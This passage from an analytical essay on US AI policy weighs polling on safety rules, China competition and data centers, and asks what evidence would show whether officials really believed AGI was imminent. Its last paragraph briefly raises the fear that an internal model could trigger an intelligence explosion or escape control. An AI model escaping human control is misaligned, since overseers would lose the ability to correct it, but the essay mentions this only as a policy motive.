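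| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | US adults | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

Poll responses depend heavily on how the question is worded. Safety standards that only slow AI down are easy to support. *Politico*'s question made the downside clearer, and respondents were divided, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

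Mentioning China doesn't always produce a close result. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about 80% preferred careful development and 20% preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). "Careful" is an easy word to agree with, so the Change Research question seems a fairer test. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference in another poll, but an artists' coalition that campaigns for AI rules paid for it.

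Most Americans also want the US to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, though RAND didn't ask what they would give up for it. Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 and found that majorities supported keeping the lead, slowing China and setting stricter rules at home.

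The March 2025 survey is evidence against public demand as a cause. Most voters already wanted stricter rules, but the Trump administration spent much of that year trying to remove rules. It could do this at little political risk because few people vote on AI. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 4% named AI as the first or second most important issue.

Data centers are a more concrete concern for voters, but opposition to them hasn't stopped federal support. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,397 adults opposed having one in their community.

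Public opinion may have mattered more by the fall of 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Days before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These views could help explain why Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies.

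They don't explain his talks with China. In the May Fox News poll, voters split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

Internal memos would help most in separating belief in imminent AGI from other motives. Memos sent to Sullivan before October 2022 might show whether his staff argued from AGI, weapons or the general importance of compute. The results of his simulation might show whether officials thought a lead of a few months could be decisive. Drafts of the Diffusion Rule might explain why its caps ran through 2027. A memo that cited imminent AGI to colleagues who already wanted to hold China back would be especially good evidence that the belief was sincere, because the writer wouldn't have needed the extra argument.

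Without such records, the best evidence comes from decisions where the motives would lead to different choices. One is whether to let friendly countries buy large numbers of AI chips. Nvidia and officials worried about Huawei would favor these sales, but someone who expects AGI in two years would not. Biden capped the sales, and Trump repealed the caps. Belief in imminent AGI would explain this difference well, though Biden's officials also worried about smuggling.

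Rules for AI models that a company uses only internally would be an even better test. Such a model can't help a terrorist or an ordinary hacker unless someone steals it, and most voters never hear about it. Restricting its use would slow American companies, so officials would do it mainly out of fear that the model might start an intelligence explosion or escape control, not to help business or compete with China. Neither administration imposed such a restriction. Biden's officials came closest, with voluntary tests of whether a model could automate AI research and the requirement to report training runs.
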